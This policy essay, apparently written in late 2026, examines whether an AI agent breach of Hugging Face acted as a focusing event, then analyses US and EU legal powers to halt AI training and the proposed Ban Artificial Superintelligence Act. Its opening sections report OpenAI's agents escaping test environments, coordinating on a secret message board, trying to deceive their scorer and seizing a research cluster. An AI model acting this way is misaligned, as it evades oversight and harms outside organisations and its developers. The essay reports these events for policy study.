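When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not whose it was. Early coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as a shift from hackers using AI to attacks led by AI. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, classed it as harm to property.

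Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company used an openly downloadable model instead and advised other defenders to have one ready. So for the first five days, the most prominent lesson was that defenders needed better access to capable AI, which gave little support for halting its development.

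On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 21 July the company publicly accepted responsibility. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) described "an unprecedented cyber incident" and recommended stronger containment, monitoring and defensive tools. OpenAI first described the secret message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The two detailed reports came out on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

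From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported its test environments. This takeover got much less scrutiny, and the outside investigators did not cover it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it may be more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) says he spent three days reading the two reports to work out what had happened, and few legislators are likely to do the same. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, was still urging Congress to demand a full account of the takeover under oath.

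### Other incidents and a resignation

Other companies besides OpenAI had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. By then, METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Most of these drew far less attention than the Hugging Face breach.

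In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to a Persian-language news report, HeadTopics' *خروج غیرقابل کنترل عاملهای هوش مصنوعی اوپنایآی از محیط ایزوله*, he had previously worked at OpenAI and wrote on social media that both companies were behaving irresponsibly by racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A company's own safety staff rarely support a departing critic publicly, which may be partly why the resignation attracted attention.

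In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence, although Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a router installation caused the aviation problem, JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of a connection to malicious AI.

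### How the incidents fit Birkland's definition

The table compares four of these events with the attributes in Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event.

| Attribute | Breach of Hugging Face | Takeover of OpenAI's cluster | Coxon's resignation | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes. The attack took a few days, though its causes built up from May | Partly. It took about a week | Yes | Yes |
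| Relatively rare | Yes, for an attack on another company at this scale | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Doubtful. Other researchers had left AI companies with public warnings | Partly. Outages are common, but several large ones so close together are not |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes. The harm was modest, but it suggested a larger danger | Yes, mainly as a sign of larger danger | Weak. He warned of harm, but the resignation caused none | Yes |
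| Harm concentrated on an area or community | Yes. Hugging Face and its users | Yes, but the community was OpenAI itself | No. The warning was about everyone | Yes. Travellers and customers |
| Known to policymakers and the public at about the same time | Mostly. The breach became public on 16 July and the cause on 21 July | No. The public accounts came in August | Yes | Yes |
| Result | A potential focusing event | A warning shot, but not a potential focusing event | A focusing event only in Kingdon's looser sense | A potential focusing event, but not about AI |

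The breach fits the definition fairly well, though less so on rarity and timing. If the relevant class of event is "an agent escapes its test environment", METR's dozens of cases make it look common. But the breach still stands out as an attack on another company's whole platform, and OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale in its own systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so a few officials may have learned of it slightly before the public did.

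A larger difficulty is that Birkland's definition assumes people learn about an event all at once. In this case, they learned on 16 July of an unknown hacker, on 21 July of OpenAI's responsibility, in early August of secret cooperation between agents, and at the end of August of the efforts to deceive the scorer. The facts most relevant to a debate about loss of control came out last, when the breach was already known as a cybersecurity story.

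The takeover of the research cluster may be better evidence of danger, because agents gained control of part of the infrastructure of the company testing them. But it happened out of public view, and outsiders depended on the company to report it. Coxon's resignation fits Kingdon's idea of a powerful symbol that catches on, but Birkland deliberately excluded such symbols from his definition of a focusing event.

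Unlike the breach, the November outages caused harm that passengers and bank customers could see. Within days, a cabinet secretary was discussing superintelligence on television on the basis of a rumour. The episode is little evidence about AI itself, but it suggests that harm to ordinary services would bring AI to senior officials' attention faster than a compromised server would.

### Whether the incidents raised attention

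To measure this properly, researchers could follow DeLeo and colleagues, who studied disease outbreaks by counting entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times* for each quarter over 25 years, and estimating how both rose with the number of cases. For AI, researchers would count weekly references to loss of control, and separately to a halt, starting well before July. They would then check whether the numbers jumped after 16 July, after 21 July, or only in September.

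Bills give a rougher comparison:

| Date | Event in Congress | Relation to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI | Ten months before |
| July 2026 | Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | The same month |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce a bill that includes a pause | About seven weeks after |
| 15 September 2026 | Thune and Klobuchar still drafting a bill that builds on one from the previous Congress | Two months after, but with earlier origins |

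Congress was clearly more active on AI by mid-September than it had been a year before. Roll Call observed that bipartisan AI safety bills "keep popping up", although none had enough support to reach the floor. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee was "working hard" on a possible session to amend and vote on AI legislation. Speaker Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning the heads of AI companies to the White House.

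Not all of this can be credited to the breach. Two of the four bills had roots in earlier work, and legislators usually need weeks or months to draft a bill, so work on the Kill Switch Act may well have begun before the attack was known. Rapid progress in AI and the approaching election could also have increased interest anyway. A list of bills cannot show how many would have appeared without the breach.

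The order of events also complicates the case that the incidents were focusing events. Most of the visible activity came in September, after the detailed reports, Coxon's resignation and the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Roll Call linked the lawmakers' sudden concern to "recent dire warnings from industry", not to the breach. On the face of it, this suggests that Congress was reacting more to executives and researchers than to what the agents had done.

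But the warnings drew on the breach. In his essay, Amodei described the agents' attempt to break into the system that graded them, and argued that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning this clear before it was too late. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events, in which an event gives an organised community an example to bring to policymakers. If the breach worked this way, it influenced Congress indirectly and after a delay, and a count of hearings in late July would have missed most of its effect.

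Wiblin makes the strongest claim for the incidents, which is that the breach and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress for action on AI. He follows the subject closely, but he also wants legislation, and he offers no count or survey to support this. The claim is plausible, particularly because other possible main causes, such as Amodei's essay, depended partly on the breach. We cannot tell from the dated evidence whether Congress would have been much less active without the breach.

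### A security problem or a reason to pause

Even if the breach did raise attention, it may have been a focusing event only for AI security, leaving the case for a pause roughly where it was. Alternatively, it may have opened an agenda window for both AI security and a pause.

The evidence better supports the first reading. Most of the remedies OpenAI listed in August were improvements to its own controls, such as better isolation, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and tighter limits on access to their underlying files. Hugging Face wanted defenders to have capable models of their own, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI. A legislator who listened to OpenAI, which caused the breach, and Hugging Face, which suffered it, would have heard a lot about security and almost nothing about a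 government-imposed halt.

This framing also fits the facts reasonably well. The agents used weaknesses in ordinary software and, in some cases, passwords left exposed on the internet. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and missed warnings. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. If impossible tests and poor monitoring caused the attack, a company can fix both without stopping development.

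Leech and Fraser object to parts of this. They accept that the worst behaviour may appear only in particular conditions, such as impossible tasks, and that better training might fix it. But they say developers have to set very hard tests to find out what their models can do, and can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible. They also argue that the breach disproves the comforting assumption that a model that is only pursuing a high score can't be very dangerous. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. Better security helps with a security failure, but if developers can't reliably control what their models try to do, there is at least an argument for not building stronger models until they can.

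That argument got some official attention. Sanders and Casar announced their bill a week after the detailed reports. OpenAI accepted "pacing capabilities when needed" in its August statement and delayed some of its own training. By mid-September Johnson was rejecting a moratorium by name, which suggests that people were asking for one. Supporters of the second reading can also cite the finding that windows tend to open after several events, so the breach may have contributed to a later window even if it did not open one by itself.

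Still, none of this amounts to an agenda window for a pause, because the people with the power to act on one did not seriously consider it. Johnson mentioned a moratorium only to rule it out, and Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had plenty of power over AI companies. Thune and Cruz were working on AI legislation, but not on a pause. Sanders and Casar could introduce a bill on their own, but they needed the help of at least some of these four to get it a vote.

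Wiblin's account supports this reading, although he would like a much stronger response. He thinks the incidents made Congress more willing to act, and that measures such as better protection against the theft of AI models could now win votes from both parties. He does not think they created a majority large enough to slow AI development over the president's objections. He guesses that creating one would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the breach.

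## What existing law lets governments halt

A government that already had the legal power to halt AI development would not need to pass a new law. The US executive branch has fairly strong powers to cut off access to a finished model, and it used one in June 2026. Its powers to stop an American company from training a model in the United States are much weaker. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market but cannot order anyone to stop training one.

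The table compares the four kinds of US power that a president would be most likely to try.

| Power | Who may use it | How fast | For how long | Does it reach training inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president, or agencies acting for the president | Days, if officials invoke urgency to skip public comment | Until the act expires, which is 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | Possibly, through control over chips and computing facilities |
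| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring a national emergency | The same day | One year, renewable | Only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | The same day, by private letter | Until Commerce lifts them or a court blocks them | No, although they can bar foreign staff from working on a model |
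| Procurement and funding conditions | Any agency that buys from or funds a developer | Immediately for some contracts, months for new conditions | As long as the contract or grant lasts | Only if the company accepts the condition |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A pause would have to use this allocation power. The president could, for example, reserve advanced chips and data centres for defence work and forbid their use in training runs above a compute threshold.

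In 1942 the War Production Board set a partial precedent by closing gold mines it considered non-essential, so that miners and equipment would go to metals the military needed. It acted under a wartime statute with wording very similar to that of the Defense Production Act (DPA). But that order was meant to redirect scarce resources, while an AI pause would be a response to danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips might qualify, but a president who feared losing control of AI would have to justify the order on these grounds instead, and judges sometimes reject an official reason that they think is a pretext.

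Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase supply. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it for medical supplies. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the second Trump administration turned to it in October 2026 to raise fuel production. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI without limits on military use. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said that no government had used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Using it to stop production on safety grounds would be at least as novel.

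President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in 2023, when he required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. In an excerpt carried by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that Biden relied on Title VII, which covers information gathering. He thinks the precedent makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but that each demand under Title I would need its own legal analysis. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

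The act's expiry date is a more immediate problem. Congress has always given the act a sunset clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the funding bill containing the extensions into law in early September. A 90-day order signed in early December would outlast its legal basis unless Congress acted. After an earlier lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably keep carrying out old ones. A ban on training is not a contract, so a developer would have a good argument that the ban had ended with the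 act.

Section 708 of the act may be more useful for a voluntary pause. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competing companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The sunset clause does not apply to this section. Developers that wanted to slow down together but feared an antitrust suit could use such an agreement, though nobody could force a company to join.

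### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US financial sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad, so the law is a poor fit when the supposed danger is a model that an American company is training in Texas. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders in the company or describe the threat as foreign theft of the model, but either argument would stretch the statute.

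Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) reaches further than export law in some respects, and that US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But the essay considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for restricting access to AI models. The Berman Amendment stops presidents from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Supreme Court also struck down the administration's IEEPA tariffs in February 2026, which makes it riskier to base another large economic measure on the statute.

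### Export controls and the June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

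Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

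Lawyers disagree about whether it was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible. He considered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the clearest fit for export law, but ordinary users never receive them. Commerce might also treat dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. He was more doubtful about remote access by itself, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law fell short. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the main statute more broadly, arguing that it authorises controls on commercial AI that also has military uses.

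The Harvard essay is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who prompts a model sees its answer and never the underlying technology. The government's best reply is that a rival can collect enough answers from a model to train a copy. The essay counters that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules.

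None of these theories covers American staff training a model on American servers. A licence requirement for the weights could still disrupt training by shutting out foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein says the leading companies depend on them. But citizens and permanent residents could carry on, so the project would be slower and understaffed.

The June episode also weakens the claim that there is no pause because no legally workable mechanism is ready. An administration that had loudly opposed AI regulation ordered a shutdown about 24 hours after learning of a problem, even though many lawyers doubted the legal theory it used. The legal case for halting training would be even weaker, but the lack of any comparable attempt is probably due more to a lack of will than to legal obstacles.

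### Procurement and funding conditions

Federal agencies can refuse to buy from a company or attach conditions to its funding. In early 2026 the Pentagon went unusually far and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that businesses using the company's models could no longer work with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court and kept developing AI. By June it had released the two models that the Commerce Department then targeted.

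A developer could also avoid a condition such as "no contracts for companies that train above this threshold" by giving up the federal money and continuing to train. Conditions on grants are also politically contested. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the autumn funding law temporarily blocked a proposed change to federal grant rules, and the administration's power to withhold or condition funds was likely to be an issue in December's budget negotiations.

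### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

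Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

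The clause limits what officials can claim that section 3 of Executive Order 14409 allows, though people sometimes read it as a ban on licensing. It does not stop them from using another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The president could also revoke the order at any time. A pause would therefore not conflict with the order, but the order would not provide a legal basis for one.

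In practice the scheme may be less voluntary than the text implies. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. By October, Conner was calling it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), although the administration had not published the framework. Either way, the scheme applies to release, so a developer could finish months of training before the 30 days began. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

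### How companies could challenge a halt in court

The strongest legal challenge to a halt would probably rest on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims power over matters of vast economic and political importance. An order halting the country's most valuable research under a statute about defence supplies would be an obvious target. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the doctrine was central to the February tariff ruling, and an Anthropic customer relied on it when it sued over the June order. The government would reply that Congress deliberately writes emergency laws in broad terms. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine does not belong in national security and foreign affairs cases, but the tariffs were struck down anyway.

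Companies would also argue that a halt violates their freedom of speech. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. More recently, federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could discourage parody and satire, as LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes. Those laws restricted particular content, and courts are more lenient towards rules that apply regardless of content, as a compute threshold does. The speech argument is therefore probably stronger against an order cutting off a released model, which people already use to read and write, than against a limit on training.

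Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away its property or business, but there are exceptions for emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, with a prompt hearing afterwards. A general rule for every developer above a threshold needs no individual hearings. An order aimed at one company would be more vulnerable to a due process challenge, especially if it was as vague as the June letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the security concern.

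The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. Developers could argue that a pause takes their property by making billions of dollars' worth of chips temporarily useless. The precedents mostly favour the government. In 1958, the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War, and in 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Even if a claim succeeded, the companies would normally receive money and the pause would stay in force.

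### A 90-day halt, from signature to hearing

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 a president orders a 90-day halt to all training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting rule. The president cites Title I of the Defense Production Act and finds that advanced chips are scarce. The president also declares an emergency under IEEPA and directs Commerce to send letters restricting foreign access to model weights.

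Government lawyers would have reviewed the draft before it was signed. That afternoon, Commerce would send orders to the developers and cloud companies it knew about. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could stop a run and resume it later without losing much work. The government would find it harder to check that they had stopped. Trump repealed Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, so officials would have to demand new reports or trust what companies told them.

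*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) recommends that the government halt a dangerous system within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, and that responsibility be divided more clearly between agencies. Commerce, Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security would all have some claim to authority over such an order, and two days is not long to settle which of them is in charge. Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would have strengthened Homeland Security's claim.

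A developer could sue by Tuesday or Wednesday. In June the first lawsuit came after 11 days, from a customer, Legion LegalTech, perhaps because Anthropic preferred to negotiate. Companies facing a three-month halt would have more reason to hurry, and their lawyers would ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or two. The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and what fairness and the public interest favored. A classified briefing about an immediate danger might well persuade the judge to leave the halt in place for the time being.

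The Defense Production Act would expire on Friday unless Congress had extended it in a year-end funding deal. Without an extension, the government would lose its best argument before the first full hearing and be left with IEEPA and export controls, neither of which clearly covers domestic training.

The hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the order until the case was decided, might come two to four weeks after the order was signed. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 gives a rough idea of the pace. He issued his order on 8 April, and a judge refused to block it the next day. A second judge ruled against him about three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did so on 2 June, 55 days after he issued the order.

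The developers would probably win an injunction, because the scarcity finding looks like a pretext and Congress has never clearly authorised a halt to AI research. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2025, though, such injunctions generally protect only those who sued. One company could resume training while rivals that had not sued remained bound, so those rivals would quickly sue too. By then the pause might have lasted a month. A halt can take effect long before a court finds it unlawful, as Germany's 2011 reactor shutdown did, and a president who mainly wanted a few weeks to deal with an emergency might consider a month enough.

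### The European Union's market powers

The European Commission has firmer legal authority, but over a different activity. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

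The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the provider and turn any promises the provider makes into binding commitments. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

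A withdrawal order could be very costly for a developer, and it would not depend on an old statute written for another purpose. But it applies only once a model is on the EU market, because Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company in San Francisco could withdraw its model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and train a more powerful successor. A ban on European sales also would not have stopped the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

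In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so a provider that plans to sell in Europe may have to manage risks during training. The Commission could use this to influence how a company trains, but a company that gave up the European market could ignore it.

### State powers

California is home to several leading developers, so its laws could affect AI training directly. The state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it sets civil penalties for violations. It does not let any official stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar.

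A California governor could in theory declare a state of emergency, which brings broad powers over activity within the state. State law allows this in conditions of extreme peril to people or property, and lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor would have a much stronger legal case after an attack had begun than when trying to prevent one. Companies could also move training to data centres in other states.

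## The pause proposals drafted so far and whether they could work

Existing law gives a US president only a weak basis for stopping training runs, so a pause of more than a few weeks would probably need a new statute. The main candidate in late 2026 was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. (Some reports give 3 September, when they announced it.) The narrower FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a particular company or system in an emergency. Outside government, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025.

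### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had first tried to slow AI by limiting construction. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which his office called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The September bill applies to training itself. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI, with the pause starting as soon as the bill became law.

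According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would pause work on advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts a finished model), and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. After that, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval for each system before deployment.

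Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the version they introduced, the AI had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording might have outlawed products already on sale, since chatbots match many people at a broad range of written tasks. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

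Neither branch gives a developer a test to run. Applying "most domains" requires a list of domains and a decision about whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to infer it from related abilities such as hacking and deception. The bill also covers AI short of superintelligence. On a press call reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, so regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

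Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that reckless violations of the bill could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and for individuals with no company behind them. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

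In support of the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. The sponsors argue that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise, and that a law would hold them to it.

### What a threshold of 10^25 operations covers

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of text) it processes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

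The table compares this with four other models. The figures for GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 are based on what their developers published. Those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training.

| Model | Year | Approximate training operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |
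| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 |

The pause would therefore cover models well behind the frontier of 2026. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. In the EU, crossing that same threshold brings extra duties, whereas this bill would stop work on the model. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

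Supporters of a pause have reason to prefer a low threshold, because a fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer can reach the same capability after *n* years with 1/*g*^*n* of the original computation. To keep limiting developers to the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to 10^25/*g*^*n*. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency for language models improves roughly threefold a year, with wide uncertainty. The sixfold column shows the effect of progress twice as fast.

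| Time since enactment | Threshold if efficiency improves threefold a year | Threshold if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The threshold would fall to about the size of GPT-3's training run in a little over three years at the slower rate, or about two at the faster one. If the department left the threshold at 10^25 instead, a developer could stay just below it and match a run of Grok 4's size after about three and a half years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one.

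As the threshold falls, the rule applies to more people. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs around $14 million, and few organisations would spend that much. A run of 4.6 × 10^22, the three-year figure in the faster case, costs about $64,000. A university department could afford that, so inspectors would have far more runs to find.

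These are rough calculations. A pause would slow efficiency gains, since researchers find some of them through large experiments. But developers can also make a model more capable by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it compute for longer when it responds, and a count of training operations misses much of that. The yearly adjustment is a sensible response if the secretary makes large cuts on time.

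### Whether the pause would block safety fixes

Developers often repair a model by training it further. If users find that a model will explain how to make a weapon when they phrase the request as a poem, the developer can fine-tune it to refuse. A ban on modifying or fine-tuning covered systems, read literally, would forbid such repairs.

Some fixes don't change the model. A company could limit what users can ask, close abusive accounts, withdraw the product, or add a separate filter that checks the model's answers. Filters are usually small enough to train below the threshold. But if "system" means the whole product, not just the model, adding a filter is also a modification. If executives risked prison, a company lawyer might advise them to leave a known flaw alone or to withdraw the model completely.

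The sponsors evidently want some modifications to happen. Their department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, and could order a system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. But the pause applies while the department is still being set up, so a developer that found a flaw in the first month might have nobody to ask for permission to fix it.

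The ban on modification would also affect people outside the large companies. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold. A graduate student who fine-tuned it to study deception would be modifying a covered system, and the criminal penalties also apply to unaffiliated individuals.

An exemption for safety work would solve much of this, but developers could abuse it. Fine-tuning on human ratings, which safety researchers helped to develop, made models better behaved but also much more useful, and helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. A narrow exemption might cap the computation used in a fix at, say, 1 per cent of the threshold, and require the developer to report the fix and test the model before and after. Congress could draft such an exemption without weakening the pause much.

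### How long "until fully staffed" could last

The end condition is harder to fix. The sponsors' one-page summary doesn't specify a number of staff or a deadline. Federal agencies nearly always have vacancies, so on a literal reading the department might never be fully staffed.

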